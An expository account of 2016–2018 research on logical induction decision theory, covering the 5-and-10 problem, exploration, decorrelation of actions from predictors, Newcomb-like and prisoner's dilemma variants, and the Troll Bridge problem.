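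If a fast program writes out an endless list of sentences that PA proves, the price of the nth sentence on day n is guaranteed to approach $1, even if the proofs take vastly longer than n days to appear. Otherwise a trader could buy whenever the price was too low, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to G. H. Hardy, who starts to trust Ramanujan's new unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones. Where no fast method finds a pattern, prices approach the frequency with which such sentences are true. If late digits of π are hard to predict, "this digit is a 7" costs about 10 cents until someone works it out.

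Unlike the proof-based agent, the inductor can assign degrees of confidence to PA's consistency. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches $1 as n grows. But the price of "PA is consistent", which puts no limit on the length of proofs, converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1, because PA neither proves nor refutes it.

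All these guarantees concern the long run. The market would still be a logical inductor if we set every price to zero on day 23. There is also no useful bound on how long prices take to become good, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical.

### Bets that are void unless the agent acts

To choose between actions, an agent needs conditional probabilities, which the market also provides as ratios of prices. Traders can bet on them using ordinary shares. If a share of "X and Y" costs 20 cents and a share of Y costs 50 cents, the probability of X given Y is 20/50, or 40%. A trader can then buy one share of "X and Y" for 20 cents and sell 0.4 of a share of Y for the same amount, at no net cost.

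- If Y is false, both shares are worthless and no money changes hands.
- If Y and X are both true, the trader receives $1 and owes 40 cents, for a gain of 60 cents.
- If Y is true and X is false, the trader owes 40 cents.

The package is a conditional contract: a bet on X at 40 cents that is void unless Y happens.

An agent faces an endless series of decision problems. On day n, it looks up the day's prices and outputs an action Aₙ, for which it receives a utility Uₙ between 0 and 1. The sentence "Aₙ = 5" has a price like any other, and the agent can look it up without simulating itself. It can also combine the prices of sentences like "Uₙ is greater than 0.3" into an expected utility.

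Logical induction decision theory (LIDT) covers any rule for choosing actions from a logical inductor's prices. The obvious rule is EDT with the inductor supplying the beliefs. People around MIRI called this LIEDT and were discussing it soon after logical inductors appeared.

### The 5-and-10 problem without proofs

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that this rule can still lead an agent to take the $5 note. In his version, the $5 note has a utility of 0.5 and the $10 note has a utility of 1. The agent takes the $5 note if its expected utility conditional on doing so is higher, and otherwise takes the $10 note.

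He builds an inductor much as in the 2016 construction, except that one trader starts with most of the money. This trader uses conditional contracts to keep the expected utility of taking the 5 near 0.5 and of taking the 10 near 0.

1. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the 5.
2. The trader's bets on the 5 were accurate, so it loses nothing on them.
3. Its bets on the 10 were absurd, but the agent didn't take the 10, so they are void.
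4. The trader has all its money the next day and does the same again.

Other traders can bet that the 10 is worth 1, but they have too little money to move the price. They also never win money from the rich trader, because the disputed bets never settle.

The conditional expectation can stay wrong without violating the guarantee about provable sentences. "If Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ = 1" follows from the rules of the problem every day, so its price must approach $1. Suppose "Aₙ = 10" costs 0.1 cents and "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" costs 0.01 cents. The if-then sentence is false only in the remaining 0.09 cents' worth of cases, so its price is 99.91 cents, close to $1. But the probability that the 10 note is worth anything, given that Aₙ = 10, is 0.01 divided by 0.1, or only 10%. The guarantee makes the error in each price approach zero, though it doesn't constrain the ratio of two prices that themselves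 approach zero. If the prices shrink quickly enough, a trader exploiting the inconsistency can make only a limited total profit.

The result resembles a spurious proof, although it doesn't involve Löb's theorem. The agent's false belief about the 10 keeps it from taking the 10, so it never finds out that the belief is false. When Garrabrant later presented the problem in his talk *What Would I Do? Self-Prediction in Simple Algorithms*, it reminded David Manheim of a robot in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* that won't cross an empty street because it has never crossed one and doesn't know whether it would be hit.

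A reader of Garrabrant's post asked how much the example depends on one rich trader. The reply was that inductors are too complicated to analyse except through bad cases like this one. The same reader suggested adding traders who insist that every action has at least some small probability. That doesn't help, because a conditional contract settles only when the agent actually takes the action, so the rich trader loses no money when the action is merely expected.

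Another suggestion, which does work for the two banknotes, is to make the market obey the rules of propositional logic exactly and give probability 1 to everything already proved. Then "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" must have the same price as "Aₙ = 10", and the ratio is correct. But the banknotes are only an illustration of the difficulty. People wanted inductors for problems where the agent can't prove what its actions yield and has to generalise from experience, and this repair doesn't help there because it relies on such proofs.

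Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, proposed a different market, in which each trader receives a possible action and predicts what would follow from it. The market rewards traders for their predictions about the action the agent took. He thought the scheme probably still suffered from spurious counterfactuals. These can arise because a trader can be right about every action taken and still predict anything at all about the rest.

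### Exploring by betting against oneself

The repair that Garrabrant considered is exploration, where the agent sometimes takes an action just so that the bets on it settle. His agent checks its own prices first, with some small ε such as 1%:

1. If the probability that it takes the 5 is below ε, take the 5.
2. If the probability that it takes the 10 is below ε, take the 10.
3. Otherwise take the note with the higher conditional expectation.

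The first two lines are the chicken rule with "is almost certain" in place of "can prove". They also supply randomness to an agent that has no other source of it. Garrabrant's talk has a simpler program that outputs "left" if the inductor gives "left" a probability below p, and otherwise outputs "right". In the long run, the inductor can do no better than give "left" a probability of p.

A cleaner version separates the decision to explore from the choice of action. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence Sₙ that amounts to "my price on day n is below ε". The agent explores on exactly the days when Sₙ is true. On those days it takes whichever action it least expects to take while exploring, so with two actions, each gets about half of the exploration.

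Suppose ε is 1%, and a share of Sₙ pays $1 if Sₙ is true and nothing if it is false. At half a cent, Sₙ is true, so traders buy and drive the price up. At 2 cents, Sₙ is false, so traders sell. Sₙ is also false at exactly 1 cent, because the price is then not below ε. If traders could respond to the tiniest difference, they would keep trading at any price. But their orders vary continuously with the price, so the market can settle so close to 1 cent that traders can't tell whether the price is below it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of such a sentence converges to ε.

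We can use the price to work out how often the sentence is true. If Sₙ were true on 3% of days while its share cost 1 cent, a trader who bought one every day would make 2 cents a day on average. If it were true on 0.2% of days, a trader would profit by selling. Neither can continue forever in a market that nobody exploits, so if the long-run frequency converges, it converges to 1%.

The running frequency of exploration need not converge, as Garrabrant pointed out in the discussion of his talk. The theorem only ensures that this frequency keeps coming back arbitrarily close to ε, so the agent could explore on many days in a row and then not at all for a very long time. The same holds on any set of days that a fast program can pick out.

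The argument about profits also explains why a fast predictor can't do much better than quote ε every day. Suppose a fast program could flag days on which Sₙ is true 5% of the time. A trader could run the program and buy on the flagged days, paying 1 cent for something worth 5 cents on average. Since traders can't make such profits in this market, no such program exists. This limit applies only to fast programs, because anyone with enough computing power can calculate the day's prices exactly, see whether the price was above or below 1 cent, and know whether the agent explores.

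In the 5-and-10 problem, exploration bankrupts the rich trader that bets the 10 is worthless. The agent now takes the 10 often enough that these bets keep settling, and the trader loses each time. Once the trader's money is gone, the expectation for the 10 rises to 1, and the agent takes the 10 on all but about an ε share of days.

### What exploration costs

On the remaining days the agent takes the 5, knowing that it is worse. This wastes little when the options are banknotes, but an agent that makes many decisions may face some catastrophic options. Garrabrant agreed with a listener at his talk that the rule was awful, but he knew of no better way to deal with spurious counterfactuals.

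An agent could explore less and less over time. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which credits this idea to Garrabrant, works out how far the reduction can go. If the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on day n, the expected number of explorations over all time is only about one, and a rich trader can afford the losses. A rate of 1/n also fails, even though its sum over all days is infinite, because the trader can restrict its bets against a good action to days 1, 2, 4, 8, .... The exploration rates on those days, 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, have a finite sum.

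The agent therefore has to explore infinitely often on every set of days that a fast program can pick out. The proposed scheme gives each such set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1, and ensures that the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k on the kth day in X. These probabilities sum to infinity over each set, yet the overall rate of exploration still falls to zero. The loss from exploring is then negligible in the long run if actions have only short-term effects, but not if one of the actions destroys everything the first time the agent takes it.

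Proof-based agents never had to take exploratory actions. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) describes the chicken rule as an implicit exploration step, but if PA is sound, the agent never acts on that rule. The rule gives the proof-based agent its counterfactuals without being triggered, whereas an LIDT agent has to actually explore on about an ε share of days. On those days it acts for a reason other than expected utility, which a later kind of troll can punish.

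Exploration also makes possible a second simple agent, LICDT, the causal counterpart of LIEDT. Both explore when Sₙ is true. On other days, LIEDT estimates the utility it would get given that it takes an action, while LICDT estimates the utility given that it takes the action while exploring. LICDT's method resembles a randomised medical trial, which assigns the drug by chance so that patients' reasons for wanting it can't distort the result. Exploration is supposed to keep the agent's reasons for acting from distorting its estimates in the same way.

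The two agents differ less than their names suggest. If LIEDT nearly always takes the 10, it takes the 5 only when exploring, so both agents estimate the value of the 5 from the same exploration days. They can disagree about the value of the 10 only if taking it deliberately yields a different payoff from taking it while exploring.

### A predictor that cannot see exploration coming

Garrabrant's next example shows what else unpredictability costs. The agent again chooses between 5 and 10, but now it also receives a bonus that depends on how strongly the market expected it to take the 5:

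Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000

Here Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) is the day's price of "the agent takes the 5". This is close to Newcomb's problem. The agent gains a little by taking the 10, like taking the extra box, but gains much more if it is expected to take the 5. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has exactly the agent's own beliefs.

With ε at 1%, suppose that the agent has a settled habit and departs from it only to explore. Counting utility in thousandths gives these payoffs:

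| Habit | Probability of taking the 5 | Payoff for the 5 | Payoff for the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the 5 | 99% | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| Usually takes the 10 | 1% | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

An agent that usually takes the 5 gets 104 on a typical day. Occasionally it explores and takes the 10. The market didn't predict this, so the bonus is still 99 and the agent gets 109. The bets on the 10 settle, and the agent learns that the 10 is worth 5 more. It begins to take the 10 on ordinary days too. As the market comes to predict this, the bonus falls until a typical day yields 11. Exploration can't lead the agent back, because on a day when it tries the 5 the bonus is still only 1 and it gets 6.

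EDT is supposed to do well in Newcomb's problem because the agent's choice is evidence about the prediction. LIEDT goes wrong here because the prediction is one of its own prices, so it can look it up. Once it knows that number, its action gives it no further evidence about the bonus. LICDT reaches the same conclusion because it judges both actions by exploration days alone.

On any single day the agent is right that the 10 yields 5 more, and a defender of CDT would say it has nothing to regret. But the bonus depends on the agent's habits, and an agent that always took the 5 would get 105 every day. Garrabrant counts the lost bonus as a failure. A predictor with enough computing power to foresee exploration would prevent it. Exploring the 5 would then yield 105 and exploring the 10 would yield 10, so the agent would learn to take the 5. Oddly, the agent earns more when the predictor knows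 more about it than it knows about itself.

Garrabrant found the same failure in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this case, the other player is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. If the agent starts out cooperating, the imitator doesn't expect an exploratory defection, so defecting gets the agent a better outcome. The agent learns to defect, the imitator learns to expect this and defects too, and both end up worse off than when they cooperated.

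*Predictable Exploration* (2017) traces these failures to the kind of evidence that exploration provides. The agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, but in Newcomb's problem it needs to know what happens when it takes the action predictably.

The direct remedy is to explore on a schedule that others can foresee, but this has two drawbacks. If the inductor can also foresee it, the agent knows what it is about to do, and its expectations for the other actions become unreliable again. And in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates predictably encourages the other to defect, so the agent would probably still learn to defect.

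To address the second drawback, the post suggests exploring whole policies instead of single actions. For example, an agent could cooperate slightly more often than it expects the other player to, which gives that player a reason to cooperate. This still fails against LIEDT and LICDT, which defect anyway. To address the first drawback, the agent could choose its policy using an early, cruder state of the market, and then apply it with the prices of a later day. The early market could not predict the exploration, so its expectations would be sound, but anyone who computed for longer could predict it. However, nobody knew how to specify a market state that is early enough to be predictable and late enough to be trusted with the decision.

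A commenter on the post saw the chicken rule and exploration as ways of cutting the logical links between an agent's choice and whatever predicts it. The agent may as well treat anything still correlated with it after this as an effect of its choice. The commenter thought some links were worth keeping, such as those to a partner in the prisoner's dilemma or to the troll under the bridge, but that an agent should deliberately cut its links to an opponent who gains by guessing its move.

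## 2017–2018: Making an action uncorrelated with its predictors

An action A and a predictor X are independent if P(A and X) = P(A) × P(X). Dividing by P(A) gives P(X given A) = P(X), so learning that the agent takes action A doesn't change the probability of X. Decorrelation means arranging the choice so that, by the agent's own probabilities, this equation holds for every predictor of the action. The agent can then treat anything that still varies with the action as an effect of it.

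In 2017, Demski described LIDT as a theory in which an exploring agent tries to decorrelate its actions from whatever could predict them. On his account, the agent can learn by experiment what its actions cause only to the extent that it succeeds in decorrelating them.

The smoking lesion problem shows how independence helps EDT. Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 90% of them smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 18% of the population smoke and have the lesion, while 8% smoke without it, so a smoker has the lesion with probability 18/26, or 69%, compared with about 3% for an abstainer. If everyone instead decides by flipping a coin, 20% of both smokers and abstainers have the lesion, so an EDT agent has no reason to abstain. The coin has the same effect as cutting the arrow from the lesion to smoking in a causal graph.

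### What independence is worth at the bridge

The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses when a certain condition, the trigger, is true. The agent would like its choice to be independent of the trigger. Crossing is worth 10 if the trigger is false and −10 if it is true, so its expected value is 10 − 20 × P(trigger given crossing). Staying off is worth 0.

Let p be the agent's probability for the trigger before it considers crossing. If crossing is independent of the trigger, crossing is worth 10 − 20p, and the agent crosses whenever p is below 1/2. If p is 1%, for example, crossing is worth 9.8. But if crossing implies the trigger, P(trigger given crossing) is 1, and crossing is worth −10 whatever p is.

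A small p doesn't protect the agent in the second case. If every crossing comes with the trigger, the agent can't be more likely to cross than the trigger is to be true, so an agent that gives the trigger a 1% chance must be at least 99% sure that it will stay off the bridge. Whatever probability it gives to crossing then falls entirely on cases where the trigger is true, whereas independence would put only a hundredth of it there.

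In *Troll Bridge*, Demski uses a Löbian proof to put a probabilistic agent in this position, provided the agent is certain of whatever PA proves. He points out that the size of the penalty then makes no difference. Even if the penalty for the explosion were only 0.000001, the agent would refuse to cross, because it isn't weighing a risk. With independence, the same agent would cross unless it was almost certain of the trigger.

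### How an agent approaches independence

The chicken rule and exploration both push an agent's action towards independence from its predictors, and Demski regards them as versions of one idea. An intermediate rule makes the agent take any action to which it assigns probability zero. This matches the original chicken rule if those are exactly the actions that PA rules out. Raising the threshold to ε extends the rule to actions that the agent would otherwise take too rarely to judge well. Letting a random number generator sometimes pick the action has a similar effect, but the randomness comes from outside the agent.

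In LIDT, exploration is nearly independent of every fast predictor. If a fast program makes a guess about the agent each day, exploration is, in the long run, about equally common after every possible guess. Demski also argued that an LIDT agent plays chicken against all proof systems, whereas a proof-based agent plays only against its own. This is because a logical inductor eventually learns to predict theorems as early as any proof system can prove them.

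When the agent isn't exploring, any independence between its action and the prediction has to come from the agent's self-knowledge. Suppose it knows that it takes one box with probability 99% and that the other 1% is noise. A predictor that has studied the agent may know the same figure. The action then gives the agent no further evidence about the prediction, because it shows only how the noise turned out.

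Demski used this observation to prove that EDT and CDT agree for agents with enough self-knowledge. In his causal graph, a decision node fixes the probabilities of the actions and is the only node with an arrow into the action. An agent that already knows its decision learns nothing from the action about what led to the decision, so cutting the arrow into the action changes none of the expected utilities. This argument is a stronger form of the usual defence of EDT in the smoking lesion problem.

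The proof assumes that the decision is the action's only cause, so when an agent randomises, it controls for every other influence on what it does. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, called this the hardest of his assumptions to accept. He had suggested that an agent which learns causes by experiment would come to satisfy the assumption in its own model of the world, because it would mistake any hidden cause of its coin flips for an effect of its action. But he admitted that this reply was weak, since the assumption still requires an absurd degree of trust in the agent's randomness.

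For predictors that remain correlated with the action, he proposed a rule he called the law of logical causality. If learning about an event would change the probability an agent assigns to its own action, the agent must treat the event as an effect of the action. This rule gives a sensible answer in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Exploration cannot make the agent's action independent of the prediction, so the agent treats the prediction as under its control and takes one box. Both LIEDT and LICDT do this.

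The rule works less well at the bridge. A reader asked what it implied about the consistency of PA, and Demski agreed that it made consistency an effect of crossing. He thought this got the agent into trouble. His comparison of LIEDT with LICDT therefore also required that an action yield the same utility whether the agent takes it deliberately or while exploring. He called this a kind of "no Troll Bridge" condition. Without it, an environment could penalize one decision theory specifically.

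### A blackmailer who can foresee exploration

Soares and Fallenstein devised the scandal letter problem as a case against EDT. It also shows what happens when exploration fails to remove the correlation between an action and its predictor. The researcher sends a letter demanding money only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. Paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal, so LICDT, as a causal theory, should refuse, but Demski showed that it learns to pay.

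When LICDT received a letter and explored by paying, there was never a scandal, and it lost $100 million. When it explored by refusing, there was always a scandal, and it lost $150 million. The researcher could predict the exploration and used that prediction to decide when to write, so exploring did not remove the correlation it was meant to remove.

Demski later noticed that an agent of this type can also refuse to pay, but for a bad reason. Suppose scandals happen on one day in a million, and the agent refuses whenever it is more than 99% sure that it will pay.

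1. If the agent were disposed to pay on 1% of days, it would get a letter on about 1% of days.
2. Almost all of these letters would arrive because it was going to pay. Hardly any would arrive because of a scandal.
3. With experience, the agent would therefore be more than 99% sure, on reading a letter, that it was about to pay.
4. The rule would then make it refuse, so it can't be disposed to pay that often.

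The argument applies until the agent is disposed to pay on only about one day in 10,000. On nearly all other days the researcher foresees a refusal and doesn't write. The agent keeps its money, but it refuses only because it is so confident that it will pay.

The same rule costs the agent a lot of money in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor fills the second box only if the agent, on seeing it full, would take only that box. If the agent kept seeing full boxes, it would become nearly certain that it takes just one, and the rule would make it take both. The predictor can foresee this, so it fills the box only finitely many times and then leaves it empty. Demski concluded that this way of exploring is awful against perfect predictors, particularly when they respond to what the agent would do after a given observation. He thought other ways of exploring did only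 a little better.

### When correlation hurts and when it pays

Decorrelation is most useful against an opponent. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player whose opponent can guess its move will lose. If both players use the same logical inductor, neither can settle on one move, because the opponent would see this in the inductor's prices and respond. Each player's deliberation stays balanced between the two moves, and each wins about half the time.

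Randomising doesn't help if the opponent sees the move before playing. Demski considers a CDT agent in this unfair version, where every move it makes gets 0 and the move it didn't make would have got 1. The agent learns that the payoffs depend on its move, but this doesn't affect its counterfactuals. It keeps choosing the move it least expects, and its estimate for each move converges to 1/2, even though it always gets 0. If a third option of not playing is worth 1/4, the agent will turn it down because it estimates that either move is worth 1/2. An EDT agent that understands the game expects 0 from either move and takes the 1/4.

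Eisenstat considers such an environment unfair to any agent. Demski blames the agent's counterfactuals, and proposes that a learning agent's counterfactuals should not be systematically correctable. Observation could easily correct this agent's estimate from 1/2 to 0. An agent can therefore be wrong to consider its action independent of the opponent's move.

In other games, independence itself leads to a worse outcome. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself and treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the copy cooperates with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is 2q from cooperating and 1 + 2q from defecting. The agent therefore defects whatever q is, the copy does the same, and each gets 1. If the agent had treated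 the two choices as certain to match, it would have compared 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperated. Demski found that self-knowledge is enough to remove this correlation, even between exact copies, as long as they explore using different random bits.

Agent Simulates Predictor is a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Nisan Stiennon's version in *logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018) uses a logical inductor for both:

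Uₙ = 1,000,000 × Pₙ₋₁(the agent takes one box) + 1,000 if the agent takes both boxes

The prediction is yesterday's price, while the agent uses today's prices and can look up the prediction. An agent that reliably takes one box gets about 1,000,000. But yesterday's price can't reflect when the agent will explore, so when it explores by taking both boxes, it gets 1,001,000. As in Garrabrant's Newcomb-like problem, the agent learns that taking both boxes is better, starts doing so regularly, and ends up with about 1,000.

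### Exploring early

Stiennon tried to let the predictor foresee exploration while keeping the agent uncertain about it for long enough to learn from it. His agent picks a day k, long before day n, and uses the prices on day k to decide whether to explore on day n and, if so, which action to take. The market on day k can't predict the result, so its conditional expectations for both actions are sound. By day n − 1, the predictor has had time to work out the decision.

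When the agent acts, it uses today's market to evaluate the action it expects to take. For an action to which today's market assigns a very low probability, it falls back on the expectation from day k, conditional on exploring and taking that action. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor foresees an exploratory choice of both boxes, so the fallback value of taking both is only 1,000. Taking one box is worth about 1,000,000, so the agent takes one box.

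The drawback is that the market on day k has less information about everything else. Stiennon illustrates this by adding a second million, which the agent gets if it takes both boxes on a day when a certain sentence X is true. X amounts to "yesterday's price for this sentence was below 50 cents", so it is true about half the time. Today's market has the information to determine whether X is true, but yesterday's market can't predict it.

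Suppose the agent takes both boxes exactly when X is true, as it ought to, and the predictor knows this. Yesterday's price for taking one box is then 50 cents, because the predictor can't tell whether X is true. On a day when X is false, the agent correctly values one box at 500,000. For both boxes it uses the estimate from day k, which is 501,000: 1,000 for the extra box plus a 50% chance of the second million. So it takes both boxes even though X is false, which contradicts the supposition, and it doesn't get the second million.

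Stiennon's repair uses the early market to estimate what each action would pay for each value of X, given that the agent explores, and today's market for the probabilities of those values. When X is false, the estimate for taking both boxes falls to 1,000, so the agent takes only one. When X is true, taking both is worth 1,501,000 and taking one is worth 1,000,000, so the agent takes both. It averages 1,000,500, slightly more than it would get by always taking one box.

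### A variable that hides the action

The repair is sound only if the early market considers X independent of the action, given exploration. Otherwise, today's knowledge of X would also bring in evidence about the action. When the two are correlated, Stiennon replaces X with a new variable Y, which should preserve as much information about X as possible while being independent of the action.

He compared this to differential privacy, the study of how to publish facts about a database without giving away any one person's entry. Here, the entry to protect is the agent's action. He measured information using the identity

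H(X given A) = H(X; Y given A) + H(X given A and Y)

The left side is the uncertainty about X for someone who knows the action. It equals the information that Y adds about X, plus any remaining uncertainty. Y therefore adds the most information when the action and Y together determine X.

To build such a Y, Stiennon takes the smallest unused piece of probability under one action and groups it with an equal piece under each of the other actions. Each group becomes one value of Y, and he repeats this until nothing is left. Because every group has the same probability under every action, learning Y reveals nothing about the action. For example, suppose that during exploration X is true with probability 70% if the agent takes one box and 40% if it takes both. The method can produce this Y:

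| Value of Y | Probability under either action | X if the agent takes one box | X if the agent takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | False | False |
| 2 | 30% | True | False |
| 3 | 40% | True | True |

Stiennon stated a theorem about agents that use Y in this way. It covers a class of problems in which the payoff depends on the action, on the probabilities that weaker predictors assign to the action, and on unpredictable sentences like X. According to the theorem, for any such problem there is a logical inductor with which the agent does at least as well as any agent that always takes the same action, up to an error that shrinks to zero.

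The proof sketch relied on a self-fulfilling belief. If the agent expects to take the best constant action and its estimates for the other actions are accurate, it takes that action. A rich trader can therefore bid up the price of "the agent takes the best constant action" and be right every time. Garrabrant had used a rich trader to trap an agent into taking the $5 note, but this one keeps the agent on a good choice. The theorem didn't guarantee success with every inductor, and the designer had to supply both k and Y. Stiennon hoped that traders inside the market might one day work out Y themselves.

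He soon withdrew the result as stated and put a note at the top of the post warning of major flaws. In a comment, he explained that the theorem and the examples work only if Y maximises the information it alone gives about X, H(X; Y), rather than the information it adds once the action is known.

In the problem with two boxes and a second million, for example, X has an even chance of being true under either action, so Y could be X itself. But the construction may instead group "X is true" under one action with "X is false" under the other. This second Y is also independent of the action and also determines X when combined with the action, so it scores just as well on the original measure. An agent that holds it fixed believes that switching actions would flip X, like someone who guesses heads, sees the coin land tails, and concludes that it would have landed heads if they had guessed tails.

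Stiennon also conceded that much depended on the choice of X, and that including plenty of information in it was not enough. This second concession is more damaging to decorrelation as a theory of counterfactuals. Many variables can be independent of an action, and independence alone doesn't determine which of them the agent should hold fixed when it imagines acting differently.

### The same difficulty without logical induction

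In July 2018, Stiennon described a simpler setting, without logical inductors, in *An environment for studying counterfactuals*. The agent outputs a probability distribution over outcomes for each available action rather than picking an action directly. The environment usually carries out the action with the highest expected utility, but a small fraction of the time it carries out an exploratory one.

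The agent starts with a prior and an observation. The prior accurately describes the whole situation, including the agent's own behaviour. Since that behaviour depends on the prior, Stiennon uses a fixed-point theorem to find a prior that is correct about an agent using it. The same kind of argument underlies reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about the likely output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The observation can carry any information about the world and may reveal whether the agent is about to explore.

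An agent that ignores the observation does fairly well. Its prior gives every action some chance of happening through exploration, so it can condition on each one. But it learns nothing from the observation. An agent that updates on the observation first may learn that it isn't exploring, and some actions then have probability zero. The agent needs to know what the observation reveals about everything except its own action, and Y was meant to provide that.

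Stiennon judged an agent by how much utility it got and how accurate its distribution was for the action it actually took. The test didn't directly check its distributions for the other actions. He hoped that an agent that did well in every problem of this kind would lead to a general method he could bring back to logical induction, and he had an idea for one.

A commenter objected that exploration is a hack and that good decisions shouldn't require a small chance of acting at random. The commenter argued that a better theory would use an agent's natural uncertainty before it finishes thinking, when it might still find a good argument for any option. Another reader asked why exploration is so common in multi-armed bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The reply was that trying a poor machine yields information for later rounds. In a single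 decision, exploration serves only to make the counterfactuals well defined.

### Choosing which links to keep

The commenter on *Predictable Exploration* who described exploration as link cutting proposed that an agent choose which links to form and which to cut. If some correlations help and others hurt, this might work better than cutting every possible link. An agent forms a link to a computation by running it and basing its action on the output. It cuts a link by running a computation that predicts its action and then doing something that makes the prediction wrong, though this isn't always possible.

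Under this proposal, the agent would early and predictably choose a policy that determines which links to form and which to cut. The choice of policy can be predictable even when the resulting behaviour is not. For example, an agent can predictably decide to cooperate with its copy and to flip a coin in matching pennies.

An agent can't learn to make the second choice by exploring single actions on a predictable schedule. It would learn that predictably showing either heads or tails loses, but it would never test a policy of showing each half the time. It has to explore whole policies instead.

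A shrewd player can exploit an agent that is still learning which policy to use. Suppose the agent tries a policy of cooperating slightly more often than it expects the other player to. The other player may see that the agent is still learning and defect until the agent becomes more generous, giving up some utility now to train the agent into a policy that can be exploited later.

Timing matters because an agent that decides early can still choose to wait, but it can't later undo the waiting. An agent that decides after less thought also lets more predictors work out its choice before they make theirs. A discussion under the post applied this to proof-based agents in the Agent Simulates Predictor problem. The predictor uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and it fills the second box if it finds a proof that the agent takes only that box. The agent uses PA alone but has much longer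 to think.

If this agent stopped early, it could reason that if it took one box now, there would be a short proof that it did so, the predictor would find the proof, and the agent would get the million. But on other problems it may need to think for longer. To know when to stop, it would need a moment when the predictor can still prove what the agent does and the agent can already prove that the predictor makes no mistakes. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes such a moment very unlikely. A logical inductor has better prospects because it can learn from experience to trust a predictor whose logic is stronger than its own, so a suitable early market may well exist.

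Nobody had a principled way to find it. Demski (2017) took up the approach in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, and Richard Ngo later asked whether consulting a still earlier market first might solve the problem. *Predictable Exploration* had already considered a series of stages, each deciding how the next should decide. But some stage has to come first, and a logical inductor's very early prices can be absurd. The first market also can't compare every way of responding to later prices, so someone has to restrict it to policies that depend on a few key beliefs.

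The original problem with counterfactuals also recurs when the agent chooses a policy. To choose its links well, the agent must estimate what would happen under patterns of links that it won't choose, and if it can predict its own choice, it has no sound basis for those estimates. One participant in the discussion suggested applying the chicken rule again, to the choice of policy. They expected versions of the same problems to reappear, but thought that repeating the step as many times as the agent's resources allow might be the best anyone can do.

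## 2018: A logical inductor that can cross the bridge

Choosing a policy with an early market, before the agent knows much about itself, handles many of the problems described so far, but not Troll Bridge. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski sketched a proof, mainly due to Eisenstat, that an agent built on logical induction ends up refusing to cross. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring. Crossing deliberately is worth 1, staying off 0.5, and an explosion 0.

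### Two habits that confirm themselves

Suppose the agent explores on 1% of days and crosses on half of those. If it crosses on all other days, it makes 198 deliberate crossings for every exploratory one, so the bridge holds for about 99.5% of crossings. The agent learns that crossing is worth about 0.995 and keeps crossing. If it stays off the bridge on all other days, it crosses only when exploring, and the bridge explodes every time. The agent then learns that crossing is worth 0 and continues to stay off.

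More exploration can't free the second agent, because exploration is what triggers the troll. An agent that got stuck because it started out with the wrong belief would just be unlucky, which isn't a paradox. But the proof sketch is for a stronger claim, that even an agent in the habit of crossing eventually stops. Let L be the sentence "if the agent crosses on day n, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that the market has a proof of L when the agent consults it.
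2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Then either the agent is exploring or the market valued crossing above 0.5.
4. A market with a proof of L values crossing at close to 0, at least if n is large enough for its prices to be roughly consistent. So the agent is exploring.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
6. So if there is a proof of L, then L. By Löb's theorem, PA proves L.

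Consulting an earlier market only delays the outcome, because that market eventually finds the proof, however slowly it advances. After that, the agent crosses only when it explores.

### A rich trader who wants to cross

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, didn't believe the argument. He thought the phrase "large enough" needed great care, and he suggested testing the argument by giving 90% of the market's initial money to a trader designed to get the agent to cross.

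Demski replied that this depends on how the market treats proofs. In one version of logical induction, the probability of a sentence jumps to 1 as soon as the theorem prover publishes it. If the prover published L, that would immediately eliminate the rich trader, however much money it had. Line 4 would then hold and the proof would work. In the ordinary version, prices move towards 1 quickly but don't jump there. Demski would have been surprised if this made much difference, but he could see how it might block the proof and thought someone should check.

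Alex Appel, another participant in these discussions, checked this in February 2018 and agreed that an agent using the version with jumps probably ends up refusing to cross. The ordinary version turned out to have a previously unnoticed loophole that favours the troll.

### Why an ordinary market obeys a proof at once

The construction by Garrabrant and colleagues gives each trader a budget and shrinks any order that could lose more than the trader has left. It calculates the possible losses under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems still allow.

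Suppose a trader has $1 and a share of the sentence φ costs 60 cents. Before anyone proves φ, each share could lose 60 cents, so the trader can afford one and two-thirds shares. Once the prover publishes φ, every remaining assignment makes φ true. Each share is then certain to gain 40 cents, so the budget no longer limits how many the trader can buy. The only limit is the largest number the trader can write down, which grows double-exponentially with the day.

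A trader with almost no money can therefore outbid everyone else combined if it waits for a proof. If a proof of L appeared, such a trader could outbid Christiano's rich trader, and the agent would stay off the bridge, as line 4 requires. Appel concluded that an ordinary logical inductor also appears able to end up refusing to cross.

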